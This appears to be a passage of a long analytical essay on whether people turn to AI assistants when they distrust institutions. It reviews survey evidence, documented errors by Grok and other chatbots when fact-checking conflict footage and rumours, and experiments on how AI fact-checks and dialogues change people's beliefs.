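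A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. This fits the substitution hypothesis, since readers who doubt their newspapers have a reason to seek another opinion. But the ranking compares uses within each market, so judging sources could rank higher in Romania than in Denmark even if a smaller share of Romanians did it. People who ask for an assessment also may not accept it.

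### Denmark and Romania

Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, compared two EU countries whose people differ greatly in how much they trust institutions. They combined several existing surveys:

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
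| Average trust in AI (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Think current laws and safeguards for AI are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Confident that the government will use AI in the public interest (approximate) | 71% | 43% |
| See robots and AI at work positively | 86% | 55% |

Danes trust AI slightly less than Romanians do, although they should trust it much more if spillover were the main influence. Substitution does not explain the figures well either, because a gap of 42 percentage points in trust in parliament goes with a difference of only 0.3 in trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Part of that difference may come from the samples, since 56% of the Romanian respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danes. Spillover and substitution could also be cancelling each other out.

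The result also depends on the question. Danes were far more positive about AI and robots at work. In an earlier Reuters Institute survey, which Lucau and colleagues also cite, 72% of Danes trusted the news and 32% trusted ChatGPT. Trust in ChatGPT was second-highest in Denmark among the six countries surveyed, so high trust in the press did not prevent Danes from trusting an assistant.

The figures on trust in AI come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

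Three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie attributes this to the greater benefits and opportunities AI offers people in emerging economies, rather than to weak institutions. In those countries, 82% reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. The samples may exaggerate the difference, because online panels in emerging economies include too many young, urban and university-educated people.

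Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model from the answers of individuals in all the countries together. Lucau and colleagues report how strongly it links each factor to trust in AI:

- confidence in AI governance: 0.62
- perceived benefits: 0.23
- knowledge of AI, including training and confidence in using it: 0.11
- concern about risks: −0.08

Confidence in AI governance covers the organisations that develop AI and the adequacy of the rules for it, which may be why general trust in parliament predicts trust in AI poorly. A Romanian can distrust her parliament and still think that AI is well regulated, perhaps because she is thinking of EU law. People distinguish between regulators. Across 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View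 AI* (2025).

The figure of 0.62 is less informative than it looks. Confidence in the organisations that make AI is close in meaning to trust in AI, so a strong link between the two is expected. People may also judge the rules adequate because they already like the technology.

### Why country averages can mislead

A comparison of Denmark and Romania cannot show whether a Romanian who distrusts parliament trusts AI more than a Romanian who trusts it. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The relationship between individuals can even run in the opposite direction to the relationship between countries, as these invented figures show:

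| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust institutions | 70% | 30% |
| Trust in AI among people who trust institutions | 50% | 70% |
| Trust in AI among people who distrust institutions | 30% | 50% |
| Trust in AI overall | 44% | 56% |

Within each country, people who distrust institutions are 20 percentage points less likely to trust AI, as the spillover hypothesis predicts. Country B has less trust in institutions and more trust in AI than Country A, which looks like substitution, but something else raises trust in AI in both groups there, perhaps a younger population or a belief that technology brings prosperity.

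To test either hypothesis, researchers therefore need to ask the same people about both institutions and AI, and to compare those people with others in the same country.

### What individual answers show

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses the largest dataset, provisional World Values Survey results from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57.4% said it was good.

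The best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. Trust in institutions was a weaker predictor, and its effect varied. Flanders and Nungsari built one measure from questions about the competence and honesty of institutions, including how corrupt people thought they were and how fair they thought elections were. They compared people within countries, adjusting for ten other attitudes and circumstances.

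In a group of ten countries that included Pakistan, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI. Confidence in institutions was relatively low in this group, so one might most expect people there to trust AI as a substitute for institutions. The relationship was in the same direction in a group of mostly richer countries, such as Japan, Sweden and the United States.

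Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven types by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The type most favourable to AI, at 62.2%, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively little confidence in institutions. Within this type, however, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI, so the type's average does not show that distrust made its members like AI. Drawing that conclusion would be an ecological fallacy, which can occur with types of people as well as with countries. The types are somewhat uncertain, because many respondents changed type when the researchers varied the method.

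A separate analysis by Flanders and Nungsari, which used hundreds of answers at once to predict views on AI, gave a more mixed result. Having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots sometimes predicted an unfavourable view of AI. This result is hard to interpret because confidence in government overlaps with many other answers in the model, and what remains after allowing for them may have little to do with trust as people experience it. The survey also did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any institution, so it cannot identify their reasons.

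Smaller studies mostly support the idea that trust in institutions spills over to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. One of them, by Chen and Wen in Taiwan, found that people with low trust in institutions also tended to trust AI less. Flanders and Nungsari cite work by Schepman and Rodway that links positive attitudes to AI with trust in general, and negative attitudes with distrust of corporations.

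For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They asked about trust in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, in ChatGPT, and in the government and its AI policies. Asking about both a domestic and a foreign assistant allowed a more specific test. If distrust of the government led people to seek an independent source, those who distrusted it should have trusted ChatGPT more than other users did.

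At low levels of trust in the government, users rated ChatGPT's competence and reliability slightly lower, at 3.38 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 at high levels. DeepSeek's rating rose more steeply, from 3.36 to 3.81, so it had an advantage only where trust in the government was higher. This suggests that distrust of the government can affect which assistant people prefer, but it was not associated with greater trust in ChatGPT, the foreign assistant.

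This result has several weaknesses. Many respondents were students, and all had already chosen to use foreign AI. The questions about the government were mostly about its handling of AI, so they measure confidence in AI governance more than general trust in the state. Some people also tend to give high ratings whatever the question, which can make trust in one thing appear to go with trust in another. This problem affects many such surveys and may exaggerate spillover.

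The clearest survey result in favour of substitution comes from a very small sample. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would consult in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend or other peer, an adult, or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and chatbots 28%. They chose chatbots most often for factual questions, such as the year the light bulb was invented.

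In three situations where most students preferred AI, those who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other humans transfer their reliance to AI. But their models predicted poorly which students chose AI, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

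Some of this pattern was also almost inevitable because students could choose only one adviser, so anyone who picked a priest could not also pick AI. The study therefore measures whom students ranked first, not how much they believed AI. And distrust of one's friends or priest is different from distrust of the police and the press.

### Drawing attention to human bias

Experiments can test whether doubts about people cause a shift towards AI, because researchers can randomly choose which participants to remind of those doubts. In research on sharing out scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, but still preferred a human to decide. When researchers drew their attention to possible human bias, participants preferred AI.

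This is stronger causal evidence than any of the surveys. It also helps explain how substitution and spillover can both occur. People may generally prefer human judgement and trust AI most where they trust the institutions around it, but turn to AI when they have a particular reason to think the person deciding is unfair. The health workers in Rajasthan trusted the state health ministry, but they had a similar reason to side with ASHABot against supervisors whose mistakes they had seen.

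Flanders and Nungsari point to another case in research by Molina and Sundar (2024) on content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a website should remove. In this case, distrust of humans could increase trust in AI under some conditions. A moderator, like an official who distributes aid, can favour his own side, and a user who suspects this may see a machine as fairer.

The effect probably extends to rumours in which the authorities have a stake. If people hear that a man has died in police custody, they have good reason to doubt the police account and may prefer to ask an assistant. The effect is less clear for a rumour about kidnappers. Villagers may suspect the police of not knowing or not caring whether a child is missing, rather than of lying about it, and an assistant's impartiality would not make it better informed.

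A change in preference also does not show that people overestimate AI, because participants reminded of human bias may have thought less of the human and no more of the AI. The surveys cannot show overestimation either, since none of them measured assistants' accuracy. The evidence suggests that some people will turn to assistants when they suspect officials of bias, but it does not show that distrustful people in general believe assistants too readily.

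People can also turn against AI when they learn of its faults. Flanders and Nungsari cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans on average. Someone who asks an assistant about a rumour may never find out that the answer was wrong. If the assistant wrongly confirms that kidnappers are nearby and no child disappears, parents may think their own vigilance kept the children safe.

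## Grok as a fact-checker in the India–Pakistan conflict and after

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under someone else's post and ask whether the post is true. Anyone can read the answer, whereas most assistants answer in private. Fact-checkers and researchers have examined many of these answers, including those from the India–Pakistan conflict in May 2025.

India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. It called the campaign Operation Sindoor. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. False claims spread in both countries. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025), the Delhi fact-checker Uzair Rizvi recalls examining about 70 false posts by the end of the first day.

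Indian television also broadcast false reports. On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Several channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi, and some said that India had invaded Islamabad and bombed Lahore. Meanwhile, the Indian government ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts in India and blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about a day. People who doubted the television reports had fewer sources to check them against, and some asked Grok.

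### Footage from Khartoum, Philadelphia and perhaps a video game

On 11 May an Indian air marshal listed the Pakistani bases that India had attacked, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. X users then shared a video of wrecked planes, claiming it showed the damage there. Grok also identified the footage as a missile strike on Nur Khan, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But the planes were at Khartoum airport in Sudan, where the army had been fighting a paramilitary force.

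The Indian fact-checking site Alt News worked this out partly from the video itself, which showed only passenger planes, one with "Sudan" written on its tail. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, led to the same video on Instagram, posted on 31 March, more than a month before the conflict. BOOM (2025) reached the same conclusion and asked Benjamin Strick, an expert in open-source investigations, to confirm the location. Satellite images showed one of the planes intact in November 2024 and damaged by February 2025.

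Posts and television channels presented another video, of a large fire, as Karachi port after an attack by the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant. Alt News found that it showed Philadelphia after a plane crash earlier that year. When users asked Grok whether the footage was authentic, it replied that the video "likely shows the aftermath of Indian missile strikes in Pakistan". It did not repeat the claim about Karachi, but named areas such as Bahawalpur and Muridke instead. Grok also mentioned a "DUNKIN" sign, the name of an American doughnut chain, but suggested that this frame might be unrelated.

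A third video supposedly showed Indian forces shooting down a Pakistani fighter jet. Alt News found that it was unrelated to the conflict and might have come from a video game. When a user asked Grok to check it, Grok answered that two Indian news outlets, India TV and Oneindia, had reported the downing of a JF-17 jet, and that the evidence "leans toward the claim being true". It also advised caution and noted that Pakistan had not confirmed the loss.

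Grok made much the same mistake with the fire and the jet. It found news of an event that resembled the video and treated this as evidence about the video. India had struck Bahawalpur and Muridke, but that did not show where the fire was filmed. Grok may have made the same mistake with the Khartoum footage, since India had announced a strike on Nur Khan. The fact-checkers instead looked for earlier copies of the footage and read the signs in it.

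If someone asked Grok about the jet because they doubted Indian television, Grok would have cited an Indian television channel's report as evidence. Rizvi said Grok's replies to questions about the television claims often gave "false credibility to disinformation".

Grok hedged both replies, and a careful reader would have kept some doubt. But its answer about the fire was false, and the warning that came with it was mostly a general one about misinformation in wartime.

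### Right answers and wrong ones

In *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*, written for BOOM two weeks after the ceasefire, Chowdhury (2025) found that many of Grok's checks on the conflict were accurate. He did not count them, and fact-checkers have more reason to write about an assistant's mistakes than its successes, so articles like this cannot show how often Grok was wrong.

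In one of the mistakes Chowdhury lists, Grok misidentified an old video of wildfires in Chile as an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. Grok also found no sign of AI generation in a video in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed to BOOM that the video was a deepfake.

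Grok also misidentified a woman in a private photograph. A user asked who the woman in a red dress was, and Grok named a YouTuber whom police had just arrested on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. The woman was the journalist Rana Ayyub. This error is closer to the situation at Rainpada than Grok's errors about the fighting, because the crowd there wanted to know who five strangers were. Someone in such a crowd today could photograph a stranger and ask an assistant, which might confidently give the wrong name.

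Grok also mishandled a rumour about a minority. In September 2025, X users shared a video of a man removing a manhole cover and said he was an illegal immigrant from Bangladesh with a Muslim name. When a user asked for details, Grok replied, according to Alt News, that the video showed a 2024 road-rage incident in Mumbai in which rickshaw drivers had beaten a political party worker to death. The man was a Mumbai resident with a different name, and the police had already arrested him. Grok neither endorsed nor corrected the claim that he was Bangladeshi, and it linked him to a killing.

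Grok seems to have done better when fact-checkers had already examined a claim. In spring 2025, BOOM's *Grok Your Facts?* described Grok's answers as fairly accurate and noted that many cited fact-checking sites. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* gives the example of a clip, in circulation for years, that appears to show the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi promising farmers a machine that turns potatoes into gold. Grok dismissed the claim and cited The Quint, which had debunked it. But nobody had yet examined most of the videos people asked about in the first hours of the conflict.

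The wording of a question can also change the answer. When a television editor posted figures comparing schools in two Indian states, Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, both gave answers that supported her. Perplexity's answer changed when another user phrased the question differently, and a more detailed question produced reasons why the comparison might mislead. A user who already believes a rumour may therefore be more likely to get an answer that confirms it.

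Because Grok replies in public, other people can correct it. In July 2025, Grok gave the wrong city for a video of a driver hitting an elderly man on a scooter. An Alt News journalist replied with a police statement, and Grok accepted the correction. Public replies help only if someone who knows the facts sees the mistake. An assistant that accepts corrections so easily might also accept false ones.

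### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

To measure how reliable Grok is overall, researchers need a large sample of ordinary requests and an independent way to judge the answers, not just a collection of errors. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the newest version of the study includes 1,555,275 requests. Although numerous, such requests made up only 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants in an earlier version of the data.

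Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. The earlier version of the paper, based on 100 posts, reported a wider gap, with 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. Even with 188 posts, the margin of error on Grok's figure could be as much as seven percentage points either way, so the study can't show whether Grok agrees with fact-checkers slightly less than they agree with each other.

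It would be wrong to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy. The fact-checkers themselves often disagreed, so when Grok differed from one of them, it may have agreed with another. But it would also be wrong to conclude that Grok is as reliable as a fact-checker because the two percentages are close. That depends on what they disagreed about, as these invented results for 100 posts show:

| | Two fact-checkers | Grok and a fact-checker |
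|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 59 | 58 |
| One chose "false", the other "partly false" | 38 | 12 |
| One chose "true", the other "false" | 3 | 30 |

Agreement rates are almost the same, but Grok contradicts the fact-checker outright ten times as often. A parent asking about kidnappers could tolerate confusion between "false" and "partly false", but mistaking a false rumour for a true one is far more dangerous.

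The published figures for Grok and Perplexity do make this distinction. In the earlier version of the study, the two assistants gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one assistant was wrong in each of these cases, so one or the other misled people at least that often. The true figure is probably higher, because both could make the same mistake, for example after reading the same false news report.

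Grok's agreement with fact-checkers across all kinds of posts is also a poor measure of its accuracy on wartime footage. Wack and Warren found that about 90% of the answered queries in their sample concerned whether a stated claim was true, and only 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic. Grok could therefore misjudge most videos and still match fact-checkers fairly often overall.

### What people ask and what Grok answers

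*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers the period of the conflict itself. It uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025, in any language and for any purpose. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of the exchanges and wanted general information in 36.6%. About half the requests were in English and 6.3% were in Hindi.

Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply received no likes, reposts or answers. Most wrong answers on X therefore reached few people directly, although a small number spread much further. Grok's replies are also less open to correction than they appear, because hardly anyone sees most of them even though they are public.

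Grok responds much faster than Community Notes, X's system for volunteers to write corrections that appear under a post once enough people with differing views rate them helpful. Grok typically replied within three minutes. When users asked it to verify a post that later received a note, they typically asked about 15 hours before the note appeared. Bobek and colleagues did not assess whether Grok's answers were right or whether users trusted them, so they cannot say whether the early answers helped.

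Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the researchers Zhou and Hou found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. If so, users now get faster answers but fewer notes, which have to convince people who disagree with each other.

Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", which gave 47,899 queries. They used another AI model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers. Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true.

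That percentage describes the mix of Grok's verdicts, not their accuracy. An assistant that answered at random would also call about half the posts true. To rule out random answering, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok was evidently not guessing, but the two assistants may share some errors, so this check does not establish accuracy.

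If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, people doubt true claims about as often as false ones. Professional fact-checkers mostly publish debunkings, and X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post is accurate, even when volunteers rate them highly. An assistant can also confirm true claims, as the Indian tiplines did.

Across all 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, Grok declined to give a verdict on just 2.1% and gave a mixed one on 20.0%. It named a source or provided a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In another 59.8%, it referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gave users nothing to check. These figures combine all subjects, so Grok may have been more careful with breaking news.

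### Later wars and other assistants

The problems with footage continued after May 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed more than 100,000 posts from June 2025 and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. In 2026, Grok also wrongly rejected genuine footage. BOOM found that after a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, Grok told users that a video of the attack came from Pakistan, then that it showed a 2021 bombing in Kabul, and later that it did come from Iran. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh, reports that Grok said pictures of the victims' graves were from Jakarta.

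Such denials could do serious harm in a country where people already suspect the authorities of hiding deaths. When a witness posts genuine evidence, an assistant may dismiss it as old or foreign, and other users may believe the assistant.

Other assistants make these mistakes too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published tests of several in August 2026. From February, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact-check, they put a neutral question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini, then asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them in answers given before publication.

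Grok made 23 of those 33 errors, at least one version of Gemini made 21, and ChatGPT made nine, with some errors made by more than one assistant. Gemini had more chances to go wrong because Full Fact tested three versions of it. Twenty-seven of the errors concerned pictures or videos. For example, ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for Israeli missile defences, much as Grok had mistaken one for fighting between India and Pakistan. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

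Publishing a fact-check often led assistants to correct their answers. Every assistant that had accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane's window as real corrected itself afterwards. In other cases, an assistant repeated the error or made a new one. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' developer APIs, which OpenAI said differ from the ChatGPT most people use. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. This could explain some of the errors, because an assistant that cannot open a link may guess from the words around it. But people often share links, and an assistant that cannot see the picture should say so.

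Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But Full Fact's own articles were online by then, and Gemini could have found the answers in them. This weakens Google's reply, because someone who has just received a rumour needs an accurate answer before any fact-check exists.

Two other tests in 2026 gave better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* put 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines, and the chatbots did well. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had already fact-checked the stories, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading chatbots with 22 questions about British public life, such as the rules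 on voter identification. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive subjects, though some were out of date.

The tests used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that assistants are much more reliable on claims people have already written about than on new pictures.

### Has an assistant's answer led to violence?

The fact-checkers who documented these errors and the researchers who sampled Grok's replies report no attack that followed an assistant's answer. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because they studied the answers and not what people did next. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users believed the answers.

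There is some evidence that people act on wrong answers in less serious ways. AFP reported in Dawn that when Grok called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda genuine, many users cited this as proof. In October 2025, Grok wrongly told users that the American news channel MSNBC had passed off a 2017 aerial shot as new. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* recounts that politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, then accused the channel of lying. Cruz later deleted his post. Some of these people may already have believed the claim and used Grok's answer only to support it.

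To link an answer to an attack, investigators would need the question and answer, timestamped before the violence. They would also need to show that the attackers knew of the answer and that it made them more willing to act than the rumour alone would have. The first step is fairly easy on X because public posts are timestamped, but 11.5% of the posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026 were no longer available by August.

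In a private chat, normally only the user and the company have a record of the answer, and the user may delete it or not want to show it to the police. If the user sends a screenshot to a WhatsApp group, encryption hides it from everyone outside the group. The answer may then spread by word of mouth to most of a village, as the rumour did around Rainpada, and people may forget that it involved an assistant. Asking the assistant the same question later would not establish what it originally answered, because Full Fact found that answers could change within days.

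Much of the evidence of a technology's role in violence can go missing even when everyone suspects it. News reports named WhatsApp in only a minority of the attacks during the Indian mob killings of 2017 and 2018. Police investigating a mob today may check phones for videos and group messages but not think to look for a conversation with an AI assistant. AI companies could search their records for questions asked about a place in the hours before an attack, but they would have to look through private chats, and a match would not show that the attackers had seen the answer.

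Such attacks are also rare compared with the number of people who hear the rumours. An assistant could wrongly confirm many rumours before one of its answers contributed to a killing, so a lack of known cases does not show that the answers are safe. Correct answers that stopped someone from forwarding a rumour or joining a mob would be even harder to detect, because there would be no attack to investigate.

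## Experiments on how an AI fact-check changes belief

The researchers who collected Grok's answers could not tell whether the people who asked believed them. Controlled experiments can measure this by showing an AI's answer to a randomly chosen group of people and comparing their beliefs with those of people who did not see it. Two experiments published in 2024 seemed to give opposite results. In one, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. In the other, a short conversation with a similar model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date. Later experiments help explain why the results differed.

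### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. The researchers had asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether each headline was likely to be true. Some participants saw its reply under every headline, some could click to see it, and a control group saw only the headlines. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

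ChatGPT rejected most of the false headlines but recognised few of the true ones. The last column shows how its replies changed the share of participants who believed the headlines:

| Headline | ChatGPT's reply | Number of headlines | Change in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 |
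| False | False | 18 | No significant change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 |

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every reply than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of that drop came from six headlines. Wrong verdicts on four true headlines lowered average belief in the true headlines by about 2.6 points (4/20 × 12.75), and unsure verdicts on two false headlines raised average belief in the false headlines by about 0.9 points (2/20 × 9.12).

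The effect of "unsure" is surprising because earlier research suggested that people treat an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim is false. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often included phrases like "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support. Participants may also have noticed that ChatGPT readily called headlines false, and concluded that the ones it was unsure about were probably true. Thirteen of the 15 unsure headlines were in fact true, but belief in those 13 did not rise significantly, which counts against this second explanation.

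The finding is tentative because it rests on only two false headlines, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. People were also about 10 points more willing to share them. If the effect on belief holds for rumours, a parent who asks about kidnappers and learns only that the assistant is unsure could end up slightly more worried.

At reviewers' request, the researchers added a group who read fact-checks written by humans. Discernment in this group was 18 points higher than in the control group. The researchers did not tell participants who had written these fact-checks, so the result does not show that people believe humans more than AI. Each fact-check opened with a clear and correct verdict and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, so accuracy and clarity could explain the advantage. The researchers also collected these responses a year after the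 others.

Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's reply did not help either. When ChatGPT had correctly rejected a false headline, participants who clicked to see its reply were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not click. The reply probably did not cause this difference. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people had often made up their minds before clicking, and that some then ignored the answer.

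### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The treatment group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which they knew was an AI. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and instructed it to change that person's mind. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

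In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence in it. After the first experiment, 27% of them rated the theory as more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. Most still believed their theory, but less firmly.

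The researchers asked participants in the first experiment about their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that it had recovered. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations reduced belief more among people who had more trust in AI or in institutions. Trust in institutions was measured only in the second experiment, where it was the best predictor of how far a person's belief would fall. One would expect the opposite if distrust of institutions made people especially ready to believe an AI. Among people with minimal trust in AI, belief still fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points.

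These figures come from the original paper. *Science*, which published it, has since issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the paper's data archive in September 2026. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. In Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

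### Why the conversations worked better than the verdicts

The same three researchers later changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones it needed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report these results from 1,290 Americans:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
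| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the original. With about 130 people in most groups, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. In a second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, a single message that addressed the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Someone who pastes a rumour into an assistant and explains why it seems believable might therefore get most of the benefit from one reply.

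*Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. A conversation that gave evidence tailored to the person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. This suggests that tailored evidence explains part of the gap between the two 2024 experiments, since ChatGPT's replies about the headlines did not address anyone's particular reasons.

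The AI also had a much easier task in the conspiracy experiments, because the researchers had decided in advance which side it should take. In a later study with the same basic design, an automated fact-check rated 91% of participants' theories false, so an AI that argued against all of them would nearly always have been right. ChatGPT, by contrast, had to work out for itself which headlines were true. An assistant asked about a new rumour has to do the same, often with less information.

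DeVerna and colleagues call this the breaking news problem, and suggest giving models live search. Grok could search during the India–Pakistan conflict, yet it sometimes found reports of the wrong event. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were still emerging. But they used DebunkBot, a chatbot designed to argue against such theories, so this too differs from asking an assistant whether a rumour is true.

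Having a choice probably matters as well. Everyone assigned to discuss a conspiracy theory received counterarguments, but when people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. Outside an experiment, a convinced believer has little reason to start an eight-minute conversation with an AI that disagrees.

### Distrustful participants and other countries

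Most of these experiments took place in the United States, but some recruited people likely to distrust official accounts. The Republicans in *Dialogues on Democracy* rejected an election result that officials had certified. Those who rejected it most firmly changed their minds most, though they also had the most room to change.

*Just the Facts* combines three experiments with 2,594 people to study trust in AI. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the reduction in belief. Even people whose trust was well below average reduced their belief by about 11 points more than a control group. Evidence seems able to persuade people who doubt its source, though less strongly.

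In one of these experiments, the researchers also asked participants whether their friends and relatives shared the belief. Among the quarter whose friends and relatives agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by about seven points. This is encouraging for places where a rumour is widely believed, but the participants were alone at a computer and did not have to disagree with anyone in person.

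Prior beliefs can also affect whether people find an assistant credible. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check climate claims. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, or already knew ChatGPT, rated the information as more credible. The design cannot show which of these differences caused the higher ratings.

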